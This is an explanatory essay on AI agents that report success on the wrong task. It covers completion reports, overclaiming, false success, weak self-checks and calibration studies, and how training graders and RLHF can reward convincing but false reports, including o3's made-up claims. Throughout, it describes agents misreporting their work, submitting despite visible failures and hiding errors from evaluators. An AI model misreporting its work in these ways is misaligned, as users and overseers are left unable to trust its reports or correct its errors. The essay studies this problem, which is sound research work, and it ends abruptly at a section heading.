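# When AI agents report success on the wrong task, and what checking their work costs

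## What an agent claims when it says a task is done

### Agents, trajectories and completion reports

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with tools attached and permission to use them. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes an agent as a loop that combines a model with tools, memory and feedback from the environment. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next choice. An action might be a tool call that opens a file, rewrites ten lines of code, runs a command or looks up a customer's order. An agent's product is whatever changed in the files or the database, and the user mostly reads a message about it, whereas a chatbot's user reads the product itself.

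People give agents tasks in short, loose sentences, according to *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study based on Reddit complaints about agents and a later survey of 73 experienced users. The agent therefore has to use its own judgement to interpret the request, choose the steps and decide how to report on them. It can depart from what the user expected at any of these stages.

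An agent's trajectory, which some researchers call a transcript or a trace, is the record of its messages, its tool calls and their results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes this record from the outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent can end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

The completion report is the closing message where the agent tells the user what it did and whether it succeeded. It may be one word or a full page with headings. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that the report matters so much because developers rarely follow an agent's individual steps, and because when work runs over several sessions, the next agent starts from the previous agent's account.

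### Three claims in one message

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 real coding sessions, reproduces an exchange in which an agent built something other than what the developer had in mind. The developer asked whether they could "paginate" a web page of trending memes. Pagination usually means splitting a long list over separate pages, with buttons or numbers to move between them. The agent agreed and built infinite scroll, where more items load as the reader nears the bottom. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent replied that the page already had "infinite scroll pagination" and that there was no need to navigate by hand.

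In a hypothetical example, an agent makes the same misreading on a shop's orders page, and this time it also writes tests. The developer asks for pagination. The agent changes the server to return 20 orders at a time and the page to fetch the next 20 on scrolling, then writes six tests and runs them. In its closing message, it reports that it added pagination to the orders page, that orders now load in batches of 20, and that all six tests pass.

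That message contains three claims. The action claim, about what the agent did, is that orders now load in batches of 20. This is true, and anyone can check it against the edits in the trajectory. The check claim, about testing, is also true, because the agent ran the tests after its last edit and all six passed. The goal claim, that this is what the developer asked for, is false, because the developer wanted pages to click through and has none.

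Agents seldom state the goal claim in a separate sentence. In this message the word "pagination" implies it, and in a shorter one "Done" might. If the agent had written "infinite scroll added", the developer could have caught the error from the message, before opening the page.

The agent wrote the passing tests from the same reading of the request that it used for the code, so they can catch a bug in the infinite scroll but can't show that infinite scroll was the wrong thing to build. One test might create 45 orders, simulate a scroll to the bottom and expect to find 40 on the screen. No test looks for a "next" button, because the agent didn't read the request as calling for one.

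This is wrong-goal work, which fulfils the agent's reading of a request but not what the user wanted. Tang and colleagues classify the error behind it as "misread developer intent". *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), a paper on tracing where agents' failures begin, uses the category "intent-plan misalignment" for an agent that misunderstands the user and pursues the wrong objective.

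The goal claim is false because it is about what the developer wanted, and the developer's next question showed that infinite scroll wasn't it. Infinite scroll does fetch results a page at a time, and the agent in the meme episode defended its work in more or less those terms, but a feature can fit the dictionary meaning of a request without being what the user meant.

Yang and colleagues found a nearly opposite case. An agent reported that it had given a list "infinite scroll", but the saved code fetched more items only when the user pressed a "Load more" button. Both cases involve nearly the same feature, but here the action claim is false, and a reader can confirm this from the code without asking anyone what they wanted.

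### Neighbouring cases

Several other ways of ending a task look similar from the user's chair. The orders page can illustrate all of them.

| What the agent does | Action claim | Check claim | Goal claim | Does the trajectory contradict the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds infinite scroll and reports pagination (wrong-goal work) | True | True | False | No |
| Adds page buttons to current orders, skips archived orders, reports all lists finished | Partly false | True for what it tested | False | Yes, if the archived list appears in it |
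| Reports a change to the server that it never made | False | Doubtful | False | Yes |
| Reports passing tests, but edited the code after running them | True | False | Unknown | Yes |
| Stops with a broken build and the error on screen | None, or true | None | None | No |
| Adds the buttons to current orders and reports that archived orders still lack them | True | True | Limited to the finished part | No |

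Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how agents report unfinished work as finished in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave agents collections of documents or code to review and used the tool calls to check whether at least one line unique to each file had reached the model. By their definition, an agent overclaims when its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts. The definition does not depend on the agent's intent or the quality of its work. A reviewer that skipped three files and still found every defect overclaims if it reports having read every file. The agent on the orders page does not overclaim, because it did everything it listed.

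Smyth and colleagues also distinguish false claims from omissions. Some agents read only part of the material but said so, and misled nobody. Others never claimed a full review but didn't mention what they had skipped. These omissions resemble the pagination case, because every sentence in the report can be true and still leave the user with a false impression. Here, though, a reviewer can find the skipped file in the trajectory.

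Some reports are more plainly false because they describe actions that never happened. One user quoted by Mittal and colleagues learned that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. *GAUGE* (2026), a paper on how far to trust automated judges of agents, describes a simulated shop customer who wanted all pending t-shirt orders changed to a purple v-neck. The agent said both modifications were complete, and the customer left satisfied. The agent had made 12 of its 13 tool calls correctly, but one pending order was unchanged.

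False claims to have checked the work are easier to miss, because the work behind them is often real. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compares the builders' final reports with the records of their work. In one part of the benchmark, six reports clashed with those records. In four of the six, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. One of these four reports came from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which described how a finished file behaved although the file differed from every version it had run.

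Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the term false success for a claim of completion that the state of the environment contradicts. In his example, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the database has no record of it. Overclaiming is a mismatch between the agent's report and its trajectory, whereas false success is a mismatch between the report and the state of the environment. The two usually occur together, but an agent can commit the second while describing each of its steps correctly. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository, but the pull request it was supposed to update (a proposal to merge code, open for review) tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy. The agent had understood the request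 and done the steps, but the pull request was not updated.

All of these are silent failures, meaning the agent delivers a wrong result with no outward sign of the error. The user may still notice it soon afterward. The developer with the memes page noticed the problem within one message, because a missing button is obvious as soon as someone looks for it.

A failure is visible when it produces an error, a failed test or an admission by the agent. In one session from Tang and colleagues, an agent joined two commands with a symbol that the user's version of the Windows command line does not accept. The error appeared at once, and the agent ran the commands separately. Advani contrasts false success with "honest failure", where the agent tells the customer that it can't apply a change or passes them to a human. Such admissions seem fairly trustworthy. *AgentSWE* found nothing in the records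 to contradict any of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. All nine reports that the records did contradict had claimed completion. The numbers are small, and benchmark tasks differ from office work, but this is what one would expect if misreporting occurs mostly in claims of success.

### What the agent's own record could have revealed

The trajectory contains the evidence that contradicts the agent's report in the cases of the skipped file, the missing refund and the outdated test run. Smyth and colleagues stress that an overclaim conflicts with tool records already in the agent's context, so the agent can avoid it just by comparing its draft report with what it did.

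The pagination report passes that comparison. What the developer had in mind would refute it, but the developer had typed only a few words. The report is therefore a sincere mistake in the limited sense that it agrees with everything in the agent's record. This leaves open what, if anything, goes on inside the model, and it doesn't excuse every misreading. Tang and colleagues attribute 44.10% of their misread-intent episodes to requests that were ambiguous or left out something important. They assign the rest another cause or none at all, and some of those episodes may well have contained what the agent needed.

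A sincere mistake can stop being sincere if the agent repeats it after seeing evidence against it. Once the developer asked how to reach the next page, the trajectory contained good evidence that they had not meant infinite scroll. The agent's second message, which explained that the page already had pagination, was much less excusable than its first.

Some cases fall in between. Yang and colleagues describe a developer whose database was missing tables. The agent added calls to a routine that creates them and said the tables would now exist, but after a restart the same errors came back. The routine had discarded every block of instructions it received because each one began with a comment. The agent found this by rereading the routine after the developer challenged it. It could have found the problem earlier, but no error message pointed to it and the agent had run no check that would have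 exposed it. For such reports, Yang and colleagues distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that go further than the evidence supports, and they note that a claim without enough support can still be true.

### Which claim a measurement tests

Researchers can compare an agent's report with a log far more easily than with what the user wanted. Most measurements of false reporting therefore test action claims or check claims, and their results are hard to interpret without knowing which kind was tested.

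Smyth and colleagues test action claims by asking whether the agent read what it reported reading. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of when coding agents should end their work, tests the check claim. Its reviewer, an AI coding assistant, looked at runs in which the agent had marked its work as verified and asked whether a relevant check had followed the last change to the code. A correct patch alone did not count as support. An agent that fixes the bug but skips the final test run therefore fails. The agent with the infinite scroll and its six fresh passes would meet both this criterion and Smyth and colleagues'.

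Advani comes closer to measuring the goal claim, because the customer-service benchmark he uses scores each run against a specification of the correct final state. That score can detect work on the wrong goal, but his labels may not separate it from other failures. They combine the score with the wording of the closing message, so an agent that cancelled the wrong reservation and accurately reported the cancellation could receive the same label as one that cancelled nothing. Human checkers upheld 92% of a sample of these labels, so the overlap may be small. The specification also fixes in advance what the customer wants, and real requests often don't.

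Tang and colleagues test the goal claim in real work by whether the developer objects in the conversation. This misses cases where the developer quietly rewrites the code or never notices the problem. They have a category for inaccurate self-reporting, but they label the pagination episode only as misread intent. Yet the agent twice told the developer that the page had pagination. Yang and colleagues drew the cases for their catalogue of unfaithful claims from the self-reporting category, so the catalogue could not include episodes labeled only as misread intent.

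## How an agent comes to report success on the wrong task

### From a reading to a report

The agent that built infinite scroll for the shop's orders page went wrong before it wrote any code. While it was opening the page and the server code behind it, it began to treat "add pagination" as "load more orders as the user scrolls". An agent may write such a choice into a plan or just start work on it. Either way, the choice enters its context, the text the model takes as input each time it produces a message or a tool call, and later steps build on it.

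Suppose the agent then misspells the name of a database field, the server returns an error, and the agent corrects the spelling. Next, one of its six tests fails because the twentieth order appears twice, at the end of one batch and the start of the next. The agent fixes that too, and all six tests pass. Both corrections bring the code closer to the agent's plan without changing the plan.

The agent writes its closing message from the same context. It takes the name of the feature from the request and the details from the work, which is how it comes to call an infinite scroll "pagination".

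The passing tests can't reveal the misreading, and Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, shows why. Suppose the request and the existing code make it 70% likely that the developer wanted infinite scroll and 30% likely that they wanted page buttons, which gives odds of 7 to 3. The rule multiplies those odds by the probability of the new evidence if the developer wanted infinite scroll, divided by its probability if the developer wanted buttons. The developer's wishes don't affect how the code runs, so six tests of scrolling have the same chance of passing in both cases, say 95%. The ratio is 0.95/0.95, or 1, and the odds stay at 7 to 3.

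Other steps could help the agent work out what the developer wants, which building, testing and summarising do not. The agent can open one more file to see whether the shop's customer list already has numbered buttons, in which case the developer probably wants the same on the orders page. It can also ask the developer. Rereading the request helps if the agent has overlooked a stated requirement, but not much if the request is one loose sentence.

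### Tests that repeat the misreading

The orders page is an invented case, but researchers have found real agents whose code and tests share a mistake. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes tests and code and revises them in rounds. The paper calls it a "matched failure" when the code passes the agent's own tests but fails the project's held-out tests. Most of the failures it analyzed were matched. The agent revises in response to its current tests, so it may never notice a defect that those tests don't exercise. The paper attributes the pattern to limited understanding of the task as well as to poor tests.

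*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) studied agents that wrote programs for finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how a structure responds to forces by dividing it into small pieces. The paper classified how failed submissions had passed the agents' own checks. In 71 cases (28.5%), the program and the reference calculation the agent checked it against shared an error or an assumption the agent had not validated.

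Many of the tests that let errors through are merely weak, though. In one of the finite element tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna allowed a margin of error larger than the movement it expected, so a program that always answered zero would have passed. Its tests passed, but its program failed all six of the benchmark's checks. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding work beyond bug fixing, describes a similar case, in which a mail-handling function was replaced with one that did nothing and returned zero. GPT-5.4 had chosen to test a mailbox whose messages had all been read, where doing nothing is correct, so its tests would pass with either function. *SWE Atlas* also found that agents sometimes tested a different scenario from the one the prompt called for because they had misunderstood the codebase, but this happened only occasionally.

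*TestSuiteBench* (2026) gives a reason to think that agents rarely misread a detailed request. Agents wrote tests from a specification, and the benchmark ran those tests on a correct implementation and on versions with planted faults. On average, 88% of the tests passed on the correct implementation. A test based on a misreading should usually fail on correct code. For example, a test that scrolls to the bottom of the orders page and expects more orders to load would fail on a page with numbered buttons. Even the best agent's tests caught only 55% of the planted faults, but the paper says that misunderstanding the specification does not explain this. These findings may not apply to the pagination example, where the developer typed one sentence rather than a specification.

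Results from longer tasks are less reassuring. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build features in stages, each with written acceptance criteria, and ran hidden tests after each stage. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, only 52.7% passed the hidden tests. Some agents tested every criterion and still failed the stage, and wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of those failures. Wang and colleagues point out that a test can exercise a criterion and still have the wrong expected outcome. The 54.4% figure doesn't separate agents that misread the specification from agents that understood it but wrote bad logic.

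In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found much the same in chains of 20 requests taken from the histories of open-source projects. Their ten agents, which include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, relied on their own tests when deciding to submit work, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. For nine of the ten, the most common mistake was breaking behaviour that the request had not touched, which is an error of execution. To remove ambiguity, Cuadron and Gupta had models from three families audit every specification against the hidden tests, and they state that the benchmark does not measure what a user intended.

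Replacing the agent's tests with someone else's doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that could check their work against the official tests passed them with a throwaway demo, and the library they were supposed to build was unused or missing. Agents without access to those tests built too little of the library.

### Errors that raise no exception

When an agent writes software, the computer automatically flags many of its mistakes. Most office work has fewer such checks. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) tested a coding agent on business tasks. They set up a fictional company in Odoo, a program firms use to keep their orders, stock, purchases and staff records, and filled it with products, vendors and prices. The agent had a command line, the database credentials and brief examples of five kinds of record. It had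 to work out the rest by writing and running its own scripts.

In one task, one customer needs 40 ergonomic chairs within 7 days for at most $12,000, and another needs 30 within 10 days for at most $9,000. The agent must handle both orders, keep a gross margin of at least 25%, minimise procurement costs and leave list prices unchanged. A checking program then compares the database with the correct end state. It scores the agent on whether it met the constraints, found the cheapest plan, linked the records properly and followed the company's rules.

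Ivanov and colleagues ran 20 scenarios of rising difficulty with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude scored above 80% on the ten easy ones, such as creating a sales order or choosing the cheapest vendor. On medium ones the agent met most constraints but missed the cheapest plan, and on the hardest it stopped meeting the constraints. Whether the result was optimal, poor or plainly wrong, the agent "almost always reported success". They give no rate, so this finding can't be compared with those of other studies.

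Ivanov and colleagues attribute the pattern to the feedback the agent received. A script with a wrong field name or a malformed request raised an exception at once, and the agent could repair it. An order that broke company policy went into the database like any other. Odoo rejected obviously invalid entries but could not flag a bad business decision. They suspect that training on coding tasks, where a script that runs is often a success, adds to the problem.

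The paper describes three errors in detail, and some come closer than others to misreading the goal. One company rule allowed purchases only from American vendors. The agent understood the rule but applied it badly. Its script looked for words like "American", "Northern" and "Catalyst" in vendors' names, although the database had a country field. In another task, the agent understood that it had to scrap circuit boards with condensation damage, but it wrongly assumed that they must be in a fridge. It searched for a storage location by that name, found nothing and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away.

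The third error is the closest to wrong-goal work. A rule required days off to be consecutive, but the agent scheduled scattered ones and reported success. It had pursued a goal with one condition missing. Because that condition was in its instructions, the agent or anyone else with the rulebook could have caught the error. The developer's wish for page buttons, by contrast, wasn't written down anywhere.

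Both models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better on the scenarios. But the uneven feedback comes from the business software, so a better model wouldn't change it.

### How much the agent's own checks catch

The agents in the Odoo experiment may have done little checking. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied whether checking works when agents do it. They ran ten agents three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. Three language models read each trajectory, located the point where the agent first had a complete solution, and recorded whether its next checks exposed an error. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official evaluator. This let them compare the result of the agent's checks with whether the solution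 was correct at that point.

Agents checked their first complete solution in 99.53% of cases, although the software around them did not tell them to. When a check indicated an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. But the checks exposed only 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and agents repaired 49.36% of the errors they exposed. Of the solutions that passed the agent's own checks, 51.52% were correct.

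The last figure is consistent with the study's finding that correct solutions passed 90.25% of the time, because most first solutions were wrong. Of every 100 first solutions, about 32 were correct on average, and 29 of those passed. About 26 of the 68 wrong ones also passed, so 29 of the roughly 55 passing solutions were correct, a little over half. Passing a check is therefore weak evidence of correctness when the work is often wrong to begin with, even if the check rarely rejects correct work.

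The checking still helped, as average accuracy rose from 31.93% for first solutions to 57.34% for final ones. The 99.53% figure is not very impressive, because the study counted even a command that confirms a file exists as a check. The labels also contain some errors, since the three labelling models were right between 77% and 87% of the time on 20 trajectories that people had reviewed.

The stronger agents exposed a smaller share of their own errors. The four with the highest final accuracy, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, exposed between 49% and 58% of their wrong first solutions, while the six weaker agents exposed between 63% and 72%. The stronger agents were far better at fixing the errors they did expose. GPT-5.5 fixed 75% of them, while Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest agent, fixed 24%. Weak agents probably make crude errors that show up as soon as the program runs, while strong agents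 make subtler ones, though Luo and colleagues did not test this. If so, better agents will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes will get past their own checks.

In the study's clearest success, the agent had to complete a proof that adding two numbers in either order gives the same result. It could hardly misread the goal, because the file already stated the theorem. The proof checker rejected the first attempt with an error, the agent changed one part of the argument, and the checker accepted the second. In most of the benchmark, the instructions also describe the required result, and the evaluator tests for it. Luo and colleagues do not sort the missed errors by cause, but given these tasks, their 61.43% mainly measures how well agents catch faulty execution. When an agent derives every check from a misreading, the rate at which it catches that error should be close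 to zero.

### When the user supplies the wrong reading

An agent can also get its misreading from the user. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes a set of tests on bug reports in which the user misidentifies the cause of the bug. In one real report, a function was supposed to average prediction scores over the labels the user listed, but it ignored the list and averaged over every label. The user noticed the wrong averages and blamed them on lists that included label 0. The agent accepted this explanation and added a special case for label 0, which left the real fault in place.

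The agent did what the report implied but didn't produce the correct averages the user wanted. This resembles the pagination case, except that here the agent had open the code that showed the diagnosis was wrong.

To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues took bug reports that at least three of five models had already solved and had a language model add a plausible but false explanation to each. They stopped the agent once it had gathered its information and was about to act, then asked various models for the next step. They counted a model as misled if it accepted the false explanation without question. Excluding two DeepSeek models that could not complete the whole benchmark, the share of cases in which a model was misled ranged from 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 49% for Qwen2.5-7B. In one case the agent edited the program to match the false explanation even though it had already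 seen code that contradicted it.

All of these models are at least a year old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Only one step was judged, so a misled agent might have recovered later when a test failed. The language model that did the scoring agreed with human judgements about 76% of the time on a sample from the benchmark.

Another part of *MIRAGE-Bench* tests whether agents submit their work despite visible evidence that it failed. One agent was repairing a function that returned rows of zeros instead of probabilities. After its edit, some rows were still all zeros, but the agent concluded that every row had non-zero values, deleted its test script and submitted. It understood the goal, and would have found the error if it had read its own output correctly.

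### Whether the agent can tell afterwards

An agent that can't find a particular error might still recognise that its work is doubtful. Most completion reports don't include a probability of success, but researchers can ask the agent for one and check its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches its actual success rate. An agent that gives ten tasks an 80% chance each is well calibrated if about eight succeed. If four succeed, it is overconfident by 40 percentage points.

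An agent's estimates of its success can be well calibrated without showing a user which tasks to review. Suppose four of ten tasks succeed. An agent that gives every task 40% is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't distinguish the successes from the failures. Another agent gives 90% to the four successes and 70% to the six failures. Its average estimate is 78%, nearly twice the true rate, but a user who reviews everything below 80% will find all six failures. Researchers call the ability to separate successes from failures discrimination. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. The first agent scores 0.5, the same as random guessing, and the second scores 1.

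Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared agents' success with estimates of that success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. Three models attempted the tasks. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success, with read-only access to the files so that it could not see test results. It made some estimates before the work, using the task description and the existing code. It made others afterward, when it could also read the finished change. In a third condition, also after the work, its instructions were to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

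| Model | Actual success | Average estimate before the work | After the work | After a search for bugs | AUROC in the three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62, 0.58, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64, 0.55, 0.64 |

Gemini 3 Pro predicted a 77% success rate for finished work but achieved 22%. The other two models were also overconfident in every condition, by 20 to 39 points. The models overestimated success more often than they underestimated it. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

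For all three models, the AUROC was lower when the agent judged the finished change than when it had seen only the task. The differences are small and, with only 100 tasks, not statistically significant, so the safe conclusion is that seeing the work didn't help much. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible change anchors the reviewer. In one task, which required a new dark-mode setting in a web browser, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work and named the main risk, that it did not know the exact name of the setting. After reading a tidy-looking change, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the change failed.

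Agents' estimates of their chance of success were no more useful when made during the work. Kaddour and colleagues asked for them a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the steps. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's, and Claude's average had dropped to 17% by the last checkpoint, below its real success rate. But confidence fell by almost the same amount on successes and failures.

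Asking reviewers to look for bugs gave the best calibration for all three models. One change was supposed to make a book identifier appear in search results. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to look for bugs correctly found that a later function would drop the identifier before anyone saw it, and gave the change a 25% chance. Reviews that looked for bugs cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary reviews.

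Part of the gain comes from a general lowering of estimates, which helps any overconfident forecaster. For GPT, the instruction lowered estimates by 0.11 on successes and 0.12 on failures, so it did not make the agent better at telling good work from bad. A standard statistical correction of the ordinary estimates improved calibration far more. Estimates fell more on failures than on successes for Gemini (0.18 against 0.05) and Claude (0.16 against 0.08), which would suggest better discernment, but neither difference is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues also tried taking the lower of the estimates made before and after the work, which improved calibration for GPT and Claude, though less than the search for bugs did.

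All of the estimates were too high. GPT rated its own changes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own, so models favoring their own work doesn't explain the results.

These findings concern execution more than misread goals. Success in SWE-bench Pro means passing fixed tests, and the failures that Kaddour and colleagues describe involve a missing detail or an incomplete change. When a request is loosely worded, the probability of satisfying the user is the chance that the agent has read the request correctly times the chance that the work fulfils that reading. With the earlier figures for the orders page, that is 0.70 × 0.95, or about 67%. An agent that answers 95% may have judged its code accurately but ignored the chance that it misread the request. Checking calibration on fixed tests wouldn't reveal this omission. A search for bugs might,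 since the reviewing agent starts from the request without the builder's plan and could read "pagination" differently. However, it runs on the same model and may well read the word the same way. Kaddour and colleagues did not test this.

Current agents, too, are poor at recognising earlier failures. In the study by Wang and colleagues, where each agent worked in one continuous session, agents did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one. Cuadron and Gupta found that models asked to judge finished code were right 53% of the time. Outside information helped more. After each failed request in a chain, Cuadron and Gupta sent the agent one message saying only that verification had failed, and allowed one round of repair. The share of chains that ended with every test passing rose from 51% to 59% on average. Restarting the agent on the same code without the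 message did not help. For the two models they examined more closely, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that verification had failed. Real projects have no hidden tests, and when an agent misreads a request, only a person who knows what they asked for can tell it so.

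## How training shapes completion reports

### What the grader can see

An agent could get outside information about its errors during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score, or reward, for each attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from a person, a set of tests, or a reward model, a second model that predicts the score a person would give.

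A grader can't teach the agent about an error the grader doesn't notice. Suppose the orders page is a training task, and the grader is a contractor who reads the closing message but never opens the page. In some attempts the agent writes that it added pagination. In others it writes that it added infinite scroll and asks whether the developer wanted page buttons. If the contractor approves the first message 90% of the time and the second 60% of the time, training will make the first kind more common, although both describe the same code. This can happen without the model planning to mislead anyone, as long as it sometimes produces each kind of message.

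*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) points out that the tests used as rewards for software tasks evaluate only the final state of the code. The agent's closing message therefore has no effect on the score. An incorrect solution that passes the tests also earns the reward, so training reinforces it.

### Feedback from someone who sees part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the person giving feedback sees only part of what the agent did. In RLHF, people compare pairs of attempts, and the system infers what they value from their choices.

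In their framework, each attempt has a true value to the person and an apparent value, which is the person's estimate of the true value from what they can see. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true one, or zero if it doesn't. A policy, meaning a model's way of choosing its actions, shows "deceptive inflation" compared with a reference policy if its average overestimation error and average apparent value are both higher. This definition doesn't depend on what the model intends or knows.

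In the paper's example, an agent installs CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its graphics chips. The user sees only the log, and the agent can add an option that discards error messages. In this illustration with invented numbers, the installation works half the time. Success is worth 10 points, no attempt 0, a failure with a visible error −4, and a failure with a hidden error −6, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing.

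An agent that leaves errors visible averages 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3 points, and the user judges each outcome correctly. An agent that hides errors averages 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2. But after a hidden failure, the user sees a log that doesn't mention CUDA and has to guess whether the agent hid an error or never tried. A trusting user who thinks a hidden error is 25% likely values that log at 0.25 × (−6) = −1.5. The agent that hides errors then appears to average 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = 4.25, which is more than 3, so this user's feedback trains the model to hide errors. The feedback favors leaving errors visible only if the user thinks a hidden error is more than two-thirds likely.

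Lang and colleagues also define "overjustification", in which an agent gives up real value to keep the user from underestimating its performance. For example, an agent might turn on a long log that the user would rather not read, to show that a normally silent installation succeeded. They prove that a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly best policy that looks worse. The proof assumes that a given state of the environment always looks the same to the evaluator.

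Two assumptions limit how far the model applies to completion reports. The first is that what the user sees depends only on the environment. Lang and colleagues leave out AI systems that tell people how their own actions turned out. A completion report does this, and it probably gives the agent more room to mislead than a log does. The second is that the agent sees everything and the person sees less. In wrong-goal work, the developer knows something the agent doesn't, and a grader who didn't write the request may not know it either.

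Training can correct for what users infer from a log if those inferences are known. In small simulations of four settings, standard RLHF never found the best policy. The corrected version found it in three, though Lang and colleagues consider one of those successes luck. The correction can't be complete for the CUDA task because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the user's feedback can't distinguish the two cases.

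### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this kind of training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. The two models were small even for their time, with about seven billion parameters each, and they gave a single answer to each task instead of working as agents. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote short programs.

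For the story questions, Wen and colleagues trained one version of the model with a reward model built from human judgements of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model built from users' preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests. People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five readers had three minutes for each story answer, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

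Training barely changed how often the answers were correct, but people approved more of them. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people judged correct, rose in all three settings. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | False positive rate before training | After training |
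|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds) than on those written before it (540 seconds), so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. After training, incorrect programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, more answers were correct and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

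Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that bugs may account for much of this. They found that the training code cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), to 482 tokens each, so in most cases the model lacked the information it needed to answer. The reward model received none of the story. When they reran one setting, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

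They then repeated that setting with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose along with the reward. This evidence is limited because they didn't repeat the human evaluation and tested only one of the three settings. *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a longer account of the same work, also reports that when they went back to the cut stories, accuracy was much lower but still did not decline during training. Something besides the missing text must therefore have contributed to the original result. They would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the programming result, where about 30% of the problem descriptions were too long to fit. Wen and colleagues replied that such cuts are common in training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read it.

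The dispute is mainly about whether ordinary RLHF produces the effect, and the experiment is poor evidence that it does. But for agents that do the wrong task, the flawed experiment is arguably more relevant than a corrected one would be, because the model lacked the information it needed, the grader couldn't tell, and training rewarded arguments that sounded right. An agent is in much the same position when it guesses what "pagination" means and its grader doesn't know either.

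### OpenAI's explanation for o3

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with that model, describes a similar problem in an earlier commercial model, o3. This reasoning model sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken, said it had completed tasks when it hadn't, or made up past experiences. OpenAI writes that models can learn such behaviour in reinforcement learning, where they may become overconfident, cheat or "'trick' fallible graders", because successful attempts earn a high reward. It adds that some deception may come from earlier training on text that contains it.

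The card offers this explanation without an experiment that isolates the cause. OpenAI's later *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) complicates it. The paper followed o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The model's written reasoning referred more and more to how its work would be graded or monitored. In many of the misconduct tests, the rate of misconduct rose or stayed about as high as before. But the rate of successful reward hacking, where a model earns a reward without doing what the task intended, remained very low across the training tasks. This fits better with a model that has learned to think about graders than with one that has often succeeded in fooling them.

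### Rewarding an honest admission

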